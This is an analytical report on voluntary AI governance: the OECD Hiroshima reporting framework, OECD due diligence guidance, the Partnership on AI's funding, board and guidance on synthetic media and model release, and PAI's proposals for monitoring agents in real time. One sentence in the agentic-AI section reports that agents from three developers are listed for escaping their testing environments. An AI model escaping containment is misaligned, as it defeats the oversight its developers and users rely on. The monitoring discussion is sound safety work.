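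The answers were also difficult to verify. Most organisations did not separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether the tests worked well. Bogen and colleagues attributed some of this to the questions, many of which were worded as "Does your organization do X?" and so invited a general yes.

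The same study found that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail than others, even though they have the staff to write more, and may refer readers to documents they control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports fit this description fairly well. Smaller organisations, which had fewer such documents, more often answered directly.

The study recommends, among many other things, that companies disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. This would probably help a sceptical reader more than any improvement to the form. It would also cost the companies more, which may be why they have not done it voluntarily.

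The team had ties to some of the organizations it was writing about. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. Another, Elham Tabassi, had co-chaired the OECD's expert group on AI incidents. If these ties had any effect, they presumably made the criticism milder.

### Why companies answer anyway

In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed staff who wrote the reports at 11 of the first 19 organisations to submit them. The interviews usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Seven of the 11 organisations were Japanese, and the others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The researchers did not manage to interview the remaining eight, which included Anthropic.

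Companies wrote their reports for different readers. Some wanted to show the G7 and the OECD that they were in line with international norms. Others wrote for regulators at home, hoping to influence future rules, for business customers choosing a supplier, or for the general public. This explains much of the variation in the reports, since an engineer at a client company and a student looking for a job need different information. Many interviewees also complained that they could not tell what some of the questions were for or how much detail to give.

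Many interviewees found the work useful inside the company because filling in the form made departments talk to each other. Similarly, the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what, according to several participants. This is the best evidence so far that the framework changes anything within companies, but it is rather weak evidence of better safety. It comes from the people who did the work, and a company can have clear responsibilities and still release a dangerous model. Other interviewees had mostly rearranged material that was already public, so their companies and readers can't have learned much from it.

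When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of companies at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. According to a post on the OECD blog, they thought a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part.

This objection has some merit, because as long as nobody checks the answers, a company that admits a weakness will rank below one that hides it. But the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for needs some comparison of this kind. Verification would remove most of the problem, because companies would no longer gain by hiding weaknesses. Ema and colleagues think that audits might work better outside the framework. They would give companies credit for the reports as an effort to be transparent, though a company can earn that credit with a report that tells readers very little.

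In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD analysed the first 20 reports. It found that larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole, and that developers of very capable models had set capability thresholds at which they add safeguards. Most organisations told people when they were interacting with AI, but few had made much progress with watermarks or similar tools. Companies that sold to other businesses tended to disclose information in contracts that the public does not see.

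The analysis is useful as an inventory of what companies report. It cannot show the cultural shift described in the OECD's blog post on the analysis, in which transparency is "becoming a norm, not an exception", because it covers only twenty volunteers. Several of them had also helped to design the questionnaire, which weakens the evidence further.

### Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

The OECD (2026) launched a second version of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It distinguishes developers of models, developers of applications and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. Several questions now have both checkboxes and space for an explanation. The new version also adds questions about AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in the OECD's public catalogue. Companies again helped to write it.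 Microsoft says it worked in the task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia.

The boxes address much of the complaint that the reports are hard to compare, because a reader can now count how many organisations claim a given practice and then look up what each means by it. The OECD still does not verify these claims.

Thirty-one organisations submitted reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD published them all on 2 October, so some were more than three months old when they appeared. Nine came from France, seven from Japan, six from the US and four from Canada. France had none in 2025, and the most likely reason for the increase is that it held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Four more organisations had reported by 19 November.

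Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again by 19 November. The OECD asks for a new report every year and can remove an organisation from the brand's page if it misses one. More than 50 organisations promised at the launch to use the new version, and about 20 of them had done so by 19 November. The OECD had encouraged them to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but it will now accept reports until 15 January 2027.

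Among the leading developers that could have taken part, the record by 19 November 2026 was:

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Other involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | On the first task force |
| Google | Yes | Yes | On the first task force |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | On both task forces |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | On the first task force |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Pledged in May 2026 |
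| Amazon | Yes | No | On the first task force; pledged in May 2026 |
| Mistral AI | No | No | On the first task force; pledged in May 2026 |
| Meta | No | No | On the first task force |
| xAI | No | No | None known |

Amazon and Mistral may just be late. Meta's failure to respond is harder to excuse, since it helped design the questionnaire but has not answered it in either year. Companies face no consequences for not responding. Readers who want to know how Meta or xAI manages risk have to use other sources.

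The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers the answers to new questions about agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems to which it connects. This matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has access to a company's email and payments. One of the eight has fewer than ten employees, so a lack of staff is a weak excuse for the others.

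Even the figure of 20 is only the number of organisations that say they have such practices. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all submitted reports in 2026, and the OECD's incidents database lists agents from all three for escaping their testing environments. A company's controls can fail even if its report describes them accurately.

### Due diligence and complaints

The Hiroshima framework gives no role to people harmed by an AI system. A second OECD instrument, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026, does give them one, at least on paper (OECD, 2026). Due diligence here means looking for harm that a business may do to people and the environment, and then dealing with it. The process has six steps, which the OECD first set out for companies in general in 2018.

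Suppose that an invented company, Cedar, buys access to Alder's model and uses it in software that ranks job applicants. Cedar sells the software to employers in several countries. It might apply the six steps like this:

1. **Build responsibility into its policies.** Cedar adopts a rule against discriminatory rankings, makes a named director responsible for it and writes it into its contracts with Alder and the employers.
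2. **Look for harm.** It tests whether the software ranks older applicants below younger ones with the same qualifications. It also looks at how Alder trained the model and how employers use the rankings.
3. **Stop, prevent or reduce the harm.** The tests show a bias against older people, so Cedar withdraws the ranking feature while it works on a correction, and presses Alder to fix the model.
4. **Track the results.** Cedar repeats the tests whenever Alder updates the model.
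5. **Communicate.** It publishes what it found and what it did.
6. **Help to put things right.** It works with employers to have people look again at the applications that the software ranked too low.

How much Cedar has to do depends on its part in the harm. If its own software causes the bias, the OECD expects Cedar to stop it and help the applicants. If an employer misuses a sound product without Cedar's encouragement, Cedar should use its influence, for example by threatening to end the contract. The same reasoning applies to Alder, which may never have heard of the applicants. Covering both companies is an advantage over the Hiroshima questionnaire, where each organisation describes only itself.

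The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* states that the questionnaire aligns with the guidance, so a Hiroshima report could serve as part of Cedar's fifth step. It would be a poor substitute for the second and third steps, because Cedar could complete the questionnaire without disclosing that it had found a bias.

The guidance is also voluntary, but it is part of a system that takes complaints. About 50 governments, including those of the US, Japan and France, have signed up to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and each must run an office called a National Contact Point. A rejected applicant or a trade union could complain to one of them that Cedar had not followed the guidelines. If the office accepted the complaint, it would offer to mediate and publish a statement at the end. It could not fine Cedar or order it to pay anyone.

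OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that supports people who bring such complaints, has long objected that this is too weak. Companies can refuse to take part in mediation, few complainants get any remedy, and some of the offices sit in ministries whose main job is to promote trade and investment. AI adds a further difficulty because people may not know that it has harmed them. A worker who loses a hand in a factory usually knows whose factory it was, but an applicant whom Cedar's software ranked too low may only get a rejection from the employer, and would have to learn that the software existed before complaining about it.

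## Who pays for and governs the Partnership on AI

PAI involves civil society groups while guidance is still a draft, whereas they can take a company to a National Contact Point only after something has gone wrong. PAI's bylaws also reserve half the board for people from outside industry. But companies supply slightly more than half of its money, and critics doubt that PAI can tell companies anything they do not want to hear.

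### From six companies to more than 150 partners

Researchers at rival companies started PAI, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as interim co-chairs. It was purely an industry body for its first few months and became a multi-stakeholder one in 2017, when six directors from nonprofits joined the board, according to Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One of them was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, as Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) reported. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time. PAI's tax filing for 2018 no longer listed Amodei as a director.

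PAI had 119 partners in 2023 and 128 a year later, and in July 2026 it claimed 150 or more. Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) divides the 119 into 19 from industry, 26 from universities and 74 from civil society. By that count, companies were about a sixth of the partners. But the civil society category is defined rather broadly, since it includes OpenAI, which was already selling ChatGPT subscriptions, and the foundation of a software industry lobby group.

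Joining commits a partner to very little. Companies make a yearly contribution, and some partners sign up separately to particular guidance documents.

### Who sits on the board

The partners do not appear to elect the directors. US charities whose members can do this must explain it on their tax form, and Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, contains no such explanation. The board has its own nominations committee, so it presumably fills its own seats. If so, a civil society partner that thinks the nonprofit directors are too soft on the companies cannot vote them out.

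Whether the board meets the rule of equal numbers also depends on which organisations count as companies. The annual report for 2023 lists 14 directors. Seven worked for Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, and six came from organisations such as the BBC, the MacArthur Foundation and the Brookings Institution. The fourteenth, Brittany Smith, worked for OpenAI. The two sides were equal only if OpenAI counted as a nonprofit. Its parent was legally a nonprofit, but the term described OpenAI's business poorly.

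Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists six directors who joined in 2024, four of them from outside industry. The tax return for that year names 18 directors, half of them from companies, counting OpenAI as a company.

Directors approve PAI's overall strategy and the chief executive's pay, which was $337,293 in 2024. They do not decide what individual projects conclude. PAI says this rule stops them from dictating findings, even when the findings go against the founding companies' financial interests. The rule is sensible, but the board can still influence which projects exist.

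Microsoft's Horvitz chaired the board until 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him. Partnership on AI has since announced that Holland's successor is Jatin Aythora, who runs research and development at the BBC. Aythora is the first chair who does not work for a large technology company.

### Who pays

The Partnership on AI (PAI) received 53 per cent of its revenue from companies in 2025 and 47 per cent from philanthropy, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). PAI does not publish what each company pays. If its revenue in 2025 was close to the $9.0 million of 2024, companies gave about $4.8 million, an average of about $200,000 for each of the roughly two dozen companies on the 2025 partner list. The founders probably pay much more than this and the start-ups much less.

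The longer record, from ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, is less comfortable (in millions of dollars):

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
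| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

PAI built up a reserve in its first two years, partly with multi-year grants from the founding companies. It then ran deficits for five straight years, which used up $7.3 million, more than half of the reserve. Its staff fell from 38 people in 2020 to 28 in 2024.

PAI also depends heavily on a few large donors. Between 2020 and 2024 it received $33.3 million in contributions. US charities of its kind must calculate how much of their money comes from large donors, which for PAI meant those who gave more than about $700,000 over the five years. The portions of their giving above that threshold totalled $15.0 million, or 45 per cent of all contributions. The public return does not name these donors, who could be companies or foundations.

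The foundations' grants are large by PAI's standards. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a 2025 grant of $750,000 over a little more than three years. In May 2026 PAI received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund (Partnership on AI, 2026). Like companies, foundations have had seats on the board, so some directors on the nonprofit side have also represented funders. Eric Sears of MacArthur was vice-chair until 2023, and Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation joined the board in 2024.

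### Does company money limit what PAI says?

The simplest worry is that a company could pay for a study and get the answer it wants. PAI has a fairly good reply. Its main corporate funding goes to general costs, and PAI's *Funding Disclosure* for one study, which names Apple as a donor, explains that PAI does not let companies earmark this money, to keep them from steering particular projects.

A company that dislikes PAI's work can stop paying, and staff who know this may avoid a subject without anyone asking them to. For Amazon or Microsoft, $200,000 is trivial, but it is more than PAI pays most of its senior staff. Five years of deficits must have made the loss of a donor more worrying. This kind of influence leaves no trace in the published work, so outsiders can neither prove it nor rule it out.

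PAI has sometimes been blunt in its criticism. In 2019 it reported serious shortcomings in the software that US courts use to help decide whom to detain before trial, and set out ten minimum requirements for it. But such tools were not an important business for PAI's main corporate donors, so the criticism did them little harm. A better test is whether PAI would oppose a product its donors did sell, such as facial recognition.

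### Access Now and Baidu leave

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from PAI in October 2020 and published its resignation letter. It said it was leaving because civil society had a shrinking role in PAI and because it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also disagreed with PAI's approach to risk. Access Now wanted outright bans on technologies it considered incompatible with human rights, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, while PAI worked mostly on how to use AI responsibly.

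The second disagreement would have been difficult to settle inside PAI. A body that writes guidance jointly with companies can easily advise on how to use their products well, but it can hardly recommend banning a product unless its makers have already decided to give it up.

Events that summer also lend some support to the first complaint. In June 2020 IBM left the general facial recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a national law governing it. All three were founders of PAI. They acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, after years of criticism from researchers and civil rights groups. Public pressure is a much more obvious explanation for their decisions than PAI's influence, though PAI may have played some part.

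PAI later changed its bylaws. It had ten voting directors at the end of 2020, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023). In *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, PAI announced that it planned to expand the board to 18 within three years and had opened the company seats to firms other than the founders. Capital One, a bank, is among the firms that have since taken one. PAI presented the changes as a sign of its growth and independence and did not mention Access Now.

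Access Now complained in its letter that companies listened and then carried on as before. The new bylaws do not really address this. Nonprofits had held as many seats as companies since 2017, so a shortage of seats was not the main problem. PAI comes closer to addressing the complaint when it asks companies that endorse a document to publish how they apply it, as it has done with its guidance on AI-generated media.

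No mass departure followed. The American Civil Liberties Union, Article 19 and the AI Now Institute, which are all willing to criticise the industry, were still partners in 2025, but Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which joined in 2017, are no longer listed. Being listed is also weak evidence of how much work an organisation does with PAI.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had left a few months before Access Now, apparently for different reasons. It joined in October 2018 as PAI's first Chinese company. In June 2020 *Wired* reported that it had dropped out, citing the cost of membership and financial pressure. Worsening relations between the US and China may also have mattered. PAI still has partners that work on or in China, including Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, but it has no Chinese developer, a gap that neither GPAI nor the OECD's questionnaire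 fills.

### What rivals may agree on

PAI's corporate partners compete with each other, so antitrust law restricts what they can agree on through PAI. In the US, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They usually judge joint standards case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

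Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the Court replied, in effect, that it should take that argument to Congress. In 1982 the Court held a standards body, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, liable after people with ties to one manufacturer used the society's letterhead to cast doubt on the safety of a rival's boiler part.

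For Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, the position is roughly this:

| Usually acceptable | Legally risky |
|---|---|
| Writing a list of safety tests that any company can use | Agreeing that neither will release a model before a certain date |
| Sharing details of an attack that gets around safeguards | Exchanging prices, launch plans or terms for customers |
| Publishing the results of their own tests | Agreeing to boycott a supplier that also serves a careless rival |
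| Asking Congress together for a law that requires tests | Designing the tests to keep out a competitor |

EU law draws similar distinctions. The European Commission is most favorable to standards that are voluntary, that any company can help write and that everyone can use on fair terms. PAI's published, voluntary guidance fits this description well, but the features that make it legally safe also make it weak. An agreement between Alder and Birch to delay their models, with a penalty for whichever broke it, would do more to slow a race but would carry much more legal risk. This is why Amodei asked for antitrust waivers when he called for the industry to slow down.

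### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a separate body, the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Anthropic is the only one of the six not on PAI's list.

| | PAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Any organisation that the board approves | Companies that develop frontier models |
| Who runs it | A board split between companies and others | The member companies |
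| Who pays | Companies and foundations | Mainly the member companies |
| Main subjects | AI-generated media, work, fairness, model safety | Dangerous abilities and the security of frontier models |

The most sensitive part of the discussion probably moved from PAI to the Forum, although the companies did not formally transfer any project. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. The Forum had said at its launch that it would build on PAI's work, and PAI kept working on the subject. In October 2023 PAI published guidance on releasing large models, with contributions from more than 50 organisations.

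There are good reasons to have that conversation in a smaller group. A company that has found a way to get weapons advice out of a model should not describe it to 150 organisations, some of them news outlets. But the Forum's members also discuss how much testing is enough and which risks are tolerable, and excluding outsiders from those discussions is harder to justify. Civil society groups have no seats in the Forum, which gives them even less of a role than they have in PAI, where Access Now complained of having too little influence.

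### PAI and governments

PAI says it does not lobby but wants to be useful to policymakers. It briefs officials, answers consultations and holds policy forums, the first in London in October 2023. In 2024 three NIST documents cited its work, as did publications from the US Departments of Labor and State. It also contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some public bodies, including UNICEF and the UN Development Programme, are partners. The citations and meetings show that officials know PAI's work, but not that it changed any policy.

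PAI's most prominent role so far came in July 2026, when Finlay was a co-lead at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The position gave PAI influence over the discussion, but the Dialogue cannot bind governments or companies.

It also made whom Finlay speaks for a more important question. PAI's annual report says that she attended the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 "to represent civil society". That is a generous description of the head of an organisation that gets about half its money from companies and reserves half its board for them. She is well placed to tell governments what Microsoft and the American Civil Liberties Union agree on, but governments would do better to ask each of them separately about facial recognition and anything else that divides them.

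## How the Partnership on AI writes guidance and checks its use

PAI's partners have helped to write long guidance documents on media made with AI and on the release of large models. PAI does not audit how anyone uses them, and a company that ignores both loses very little. PAI does ask organisations that sign up to the media guidance to publish an account of how they applied it, and its staff compare what developers disclose with parts of the guidance on large models.

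### From a problem to a published text

The best-documented example of PAI's method is its framework for synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that someone has made or altered with AI. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* describes most of the process:

1. PAI picked the problem early. It first brought a group together on AI-generated media in May 2019, according to Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), when political deepfakes were only beginning to appear.
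2. From January 2022 a steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks for a year.
3. More than 50 organisations helped to refine the draft, including start-ups, social media platforms, newsrooms and human rights groups.
4. Members of the public sent comments.
5. PAI launched the framework in February 2023 with ten named supporters.
6. The supporters wrote case studies about how they had applied it. The first came out in March 2024.

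PAI calls itself the "primary arbiter" of the wording, so a company had less formal power over this text than a government has over a GPAI report, which any member can block. But PAI needed companies to sign the finished text, so it had little reason to write anything they would refuse. It also deliberately limited policymakers' role in the drafting.

PAI changed the order of publication and comment for its guidance on large models. It published a complete version in October 2023 and then took comments until 15 January 2024.

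### What PAI asks of people who make and spread synthetic media

The original text, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), has 20 practices. Three apply to everyone and mostly concern research and ways to counter harmful uses. The others depend on what an organisation does:

| | Who they are | What PAI asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Companies and researchers that make the tools | Tell users about the tools' limits and risks, build in ways to disclose AI content, publish rules for use and try to enforce them |
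| Creators | Anyone who makes synthetic media, from studios to hobbyists | Explain how they got consent from the people shown, and disclose synthetic elements, especially where these change how an audience sees the content |
| Distributors | Newsrooms and social media platforms | Disclose synthetic content that they confidently detect, act quickly on harmful items, publish a policy |

Disclosure can be direct or indirect. A viewer can see or hear a direct disclosure, such as a caption. An indirect disclosure is stored in the file, where software can read it. PAI's usual example of indirect disclosure is C2PA, an open technical standard for attaching signed information about where a file came from and who changed it.

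Much of the framework's wording is soft. Builders should make "best efforts" to add indirect disclosures, and newsrooms should "work towards" systems for tracking where content came from. A platform should disclose synthetic content when it confidently detects it, so a platform with a poor detector is expected to disclose less. PAI partly addresses this by also asking platforms to look for harmful synthetic media with reasonable technical methods, but nobody decides what is reasonable. PAI compares the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws, but it has not set up an equivalent of the courts that usually accompany a constitution.

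Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* lists ten launch supporters: Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights group WITNESS, and three synthetic media start-ups, Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Eight more followed, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon and Apple are not among the 18.

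### Two broadcasters, one technique

The BBC and CBC each had a story about people whose identities they needed to hide. Software can replace a person's face with an artificial one that keeps much of their expression, which a blur would destroy. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024), PAI's analysis of the first 11 case studies, describes how the two broadcasters made opposite choices about whether to use this software.

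The BBC swapped the faces of interviewees in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. It both created and distributed the programme, so PAI's advice on disclosure applied to it in both roles. A newsroom should label synthetic media so clearly that no reasonable viewer could mistake it for real. The BBC's narrator told viewers at the start that the programme used face swapping, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. The caption was probably more useful, because viewers who tuned in late or saw only a clip would have missed the narrator's explanation.

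CBC News considered using AI to hide a source's identity but decided against it. It thought audiences did not yet know enough about synthetic media, and it was unhappy that the software's provider took so little responsibility for how people used it.

Both choices are compatible with the framework. PAI tells a newsroom what to do if it uses a face swap but lets it decide whether to use one, so the framework is more useful as a list of questions than as a standard that somebody could fail. CBC's decision does show how a toolmaker can lose by behaving carelessly, since the software company missed a chance to have its product on the news. But that was CBC's decision, and it might have done the same without PAI's guidance.

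### What the other case studies show

Meta publicly changed how it labels AI content, but pressure from its Oversight Board and angry users is enough to explain the changes, so PAI can take little credit for them. After a Facebook user posted a misleading edit of a video of President Biden in 2023, the Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). In May 2024 Meta began using the label "Made with AI". Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* explains that Meta found the label also appeared on content with minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. The label was inaccurate for a photograph in which AI had only removed a speck of dust. On 1 July Meta changed the label to "AI info", after what PetaPixel's *Instagram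 Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) describes as a widespread backlash.

The case can still help other platforms avoid the same mistake. Google reached a similar view from its own research. It recommends prominent labels where deceptive content could do serious harm, but warns that a simple "AI or not" label can make people worse at judging what to trust, in the Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*.

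Several companies wanted help from those that handle content before them. TikTok and Bumble both said they could detect synthetic content more easily if builders put information about its origin into the file. OpenAI added C2PA information to images from DALL·E, its image generator, in 2024, but it is unclear whether requests like these influenced the decision. Synthesia, which makes AI video, went further than most builders and moderated content at the point of creation. It said it had blocked misleading videos about cryptocurrency and sexual health before they could reach a social network.

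These accounts are weak evidence that the framework changed anything. Each organisation chose and wrote up its own example, and PAI did not check the results. Some had started the work well before they signed. In Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1 Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, an executive at Adobe, which was already doing most of this work, praised the framework because it "aligns with our ongoing commitment" to responsible AI. PAI says the exercise helped a dating app authenticate profiles and a newsroom fit AI risks into its existing standards. That may well be true, but nobody has compared these organisations with similar ones that did not sign.

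Case studies also depend on companies being frank about hard decisions. Some companies gave examples of content on the borderline between creative and harmful, while others only acknowledged that the borderline exists. Leibowicz and Cardona, who ran the exercise at PAI, concluded that voluntary commitments alone would not get companies to document such decisions.

PAI got all 18 supporters to publish a case study, including Meta, which has never answered the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire. In 2023 PAI announced that supporters would contribute a case every year, but the collection has only one from each, and the last three were published in 2025. PAI also planned to review the framework every year. Its website still has the 20 practices of February 2023, although PAI has added separate recommendations based on the cases.

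Those recommendations, from 2025, go further than the framework in places. PAI now wants platforms to give context, such as who made an item and with what tool, and wants the industry to agree on how large an edit must be before it needs a label. Although PAI works with companies that such rules would regulate, it also says policymakers must consider strict disclosure rules for synthetic media in elections.

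A company that ignores the framework gives up a place on the list of supporters and an invitation to PAI's meetings about it. It may also learn a little less from other companies' mistakes, although anyone can read the case studies PAI publishes.

### How a developer finds its rules for releasing a model

PAI's second large document covers foundation models, which developers train on huge amounts of data and others can adapt to many tasks. Partnership on AI worked on it with experts from Meta, Microsoft and other organisations, and released it a few days before the UK's AI Safety Summit. It contained 22 possible guidelines, according to Maginative's *Partnership on AI Releases Initial Guidance for Safe AI Model Deployment*. A developer does not need to follow all of them. With the online tool in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, it answers three questions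 and gets a list:

1. How capable is the model? The lowest level is for narrow models such as music generators. The middle level covers chatbots, image generators and some scientific models. The top level, "paradigm-shifting or frontier", is for general-purpose models well ahead of the state of the art.
2. How will the developer release it? It can let anyone download the model, offer it only through its own or a partner's servers, keep it inside the company, or release it for research.
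3. Is this a major update of an existing model? If so, PAI suggests going through the practices again.

Each list separates baseline practices, which PAI suggests as a minimum, from recommended ones that go further.

The levels can be hard to apply. A frontier model can drop to the middle level when rivals catch up, even though it is no less dangerous. PAI's list puts GPT-4, the strongest public model when the guidance came out, at the middle level. However, PAI also counts a model as frontier if the developer lets it carry out commands or act directly in the real world, and according to its website, one such feature is enough. Most leading models of 2026 work as agents, so by that test they belong at the top level. When in doubt, a developer should choose the higher level, but developers classify their own models and nobody reviews their choices.

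### One model to download and one on a server

Take Llama 3, Meta's language model from 2024, which anyone can download. PAI lists the Llama models at the middle level. Compare it with an invented model from Birch that is ahead of all its rivals and available only through Birch's servers. PAI's checklists for the two, both from November 2024, include these practices:

| | Llama 3: middle level, open | Birch's model: frontier, on a server |
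|---|---|---|
| Before training | Filter illegal and harmful material out of the data | Write down the plans for testing and safety, start with a small version |
| Testing | Try to retrain the model to behave badly, let outside researchers test it | Give outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time before release |
| Safeguards | Add filters that are hard to remove, publish a licence that forbids harmful uses | Check who the users are, limit how much they can do, filter content |
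| After release | Watch public forums and collect reports of misuse | Monitor use continuously, tell regulators and partners about critical incidents |
| Withdrawal | Stop supporting the model; copies remain in use | Restrict, suspend or retire the model |

The type of release explains the last three rows, but not every difference, because the two models also differ in capability. Birch can see what customers do and cut them off. Meta cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, and the person who has it can retrain the model until the filters stop working. The test in the left-hand column matters so much because Meta's only chance to try what a malicious user would try later is before release.

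PAI also spreads the work on open models among more organisations. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) gives the example of Meditron, a version of Llama adapted for medicine. Meta should document what Llama is suitable for. Meditron's makers should test the adapted model and add safeguards for medical use. A website that hosts the model, such as Hugging Face, should deal with complaints about it, and a company that builds an app for patients should monitor what happens when they use it. This division of work is sensible, but each organisation can blame another when something goes wrong, and PAI does not settle such disputes.

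Parts of the checklist describe things nobody knew how to do at the time. PAI acknowledges that developers could not build a watermark into a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and that research on safeguards that survive retraining was at an early stage. It also calls reliable audits by outsiders an "open challenge", and it refers developers to the industry's own Frontier Model Forum for help with testing methods.

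The most consequential advice concerns frontier models that anyone can download, a combination missing from the table. PAI recommends that developers of agents with new abilities "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access". A developer that wants to release such a model openly therefore has a reason to classify it as middle-level.

### Revisions and checks since 2023

The 2024 checklists revise an earlier version. Commenters on the first version pointed out that developers are not the only ones responsible for safety once others can adapt a model, according to Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*. In response, PAI added adapters, hosts and app makers. This is better evidence that public comment works than anything in the history of the synthetic media framework, because the complaint and the change are both on record. PAI has apparently not revised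 the guidance since. The newest item in its list of work on the subject, Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, dates from November 2024.

It has instead begun to measure part of what companies do. With advice from more than 30 outside contributors, Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* set out four practices for sharing information after a model's release. PAI's staff then looked for them in more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports concerning 13 developers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) gives these grades for progress between 2025 and 2026:

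| Practice | Leading organisations | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about how people use models | Significant | Limited in one table, moderate in another |
| Support research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and violations of policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Share feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

This is a better check than the case studies, because PAI chose what to look for and a company could not avoid it by declining to sign. PAI found that the public now knows more about what people use models for, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, developers report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of most other misuse is still unknown.

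PAI's grades are more favorable than the finding in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that developers became less transparent about foundation models in 2025. Both can be right, because PAI measured progress on four post-release practices, and a company can publish more about its users while publishing less about how it built the model. The grades also measure change, so a company that made "moderate" progress from a very low level may still tell the public almost nothing.

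A developer that ignores the guidance risks slightly more than one that ignores the media framework, because PAI's staff may notice. But PAI grades leaders and laggards as groups in its published summary, so any single laggard faces little embarrassment. A developer that follows the guidance can cite it. The OECD lists *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in the same catalogue of tools that companies can now refer to in their Hiroshima reports.

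### Watching AI agents while they work

In 2025 PAI turned to AI agents, which can take actions such as sending money or deleting files, while a chatbot only writes text. Its main recommendation is to monitor agents in real time. PAI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published that September, proposes automated systems that track what an agent does and stop it or call in a person when something looks wrong. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has, for instance to choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions.

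A bank might use one agent to summarise meetings and another to make payments. An employee can correct a bad summary, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, so the bank should check the second agent before each payment, during it, and across a series of payments. The last check could catch an agent that sends a hundred small sums to the same stranger, each of which looks harmless alone.

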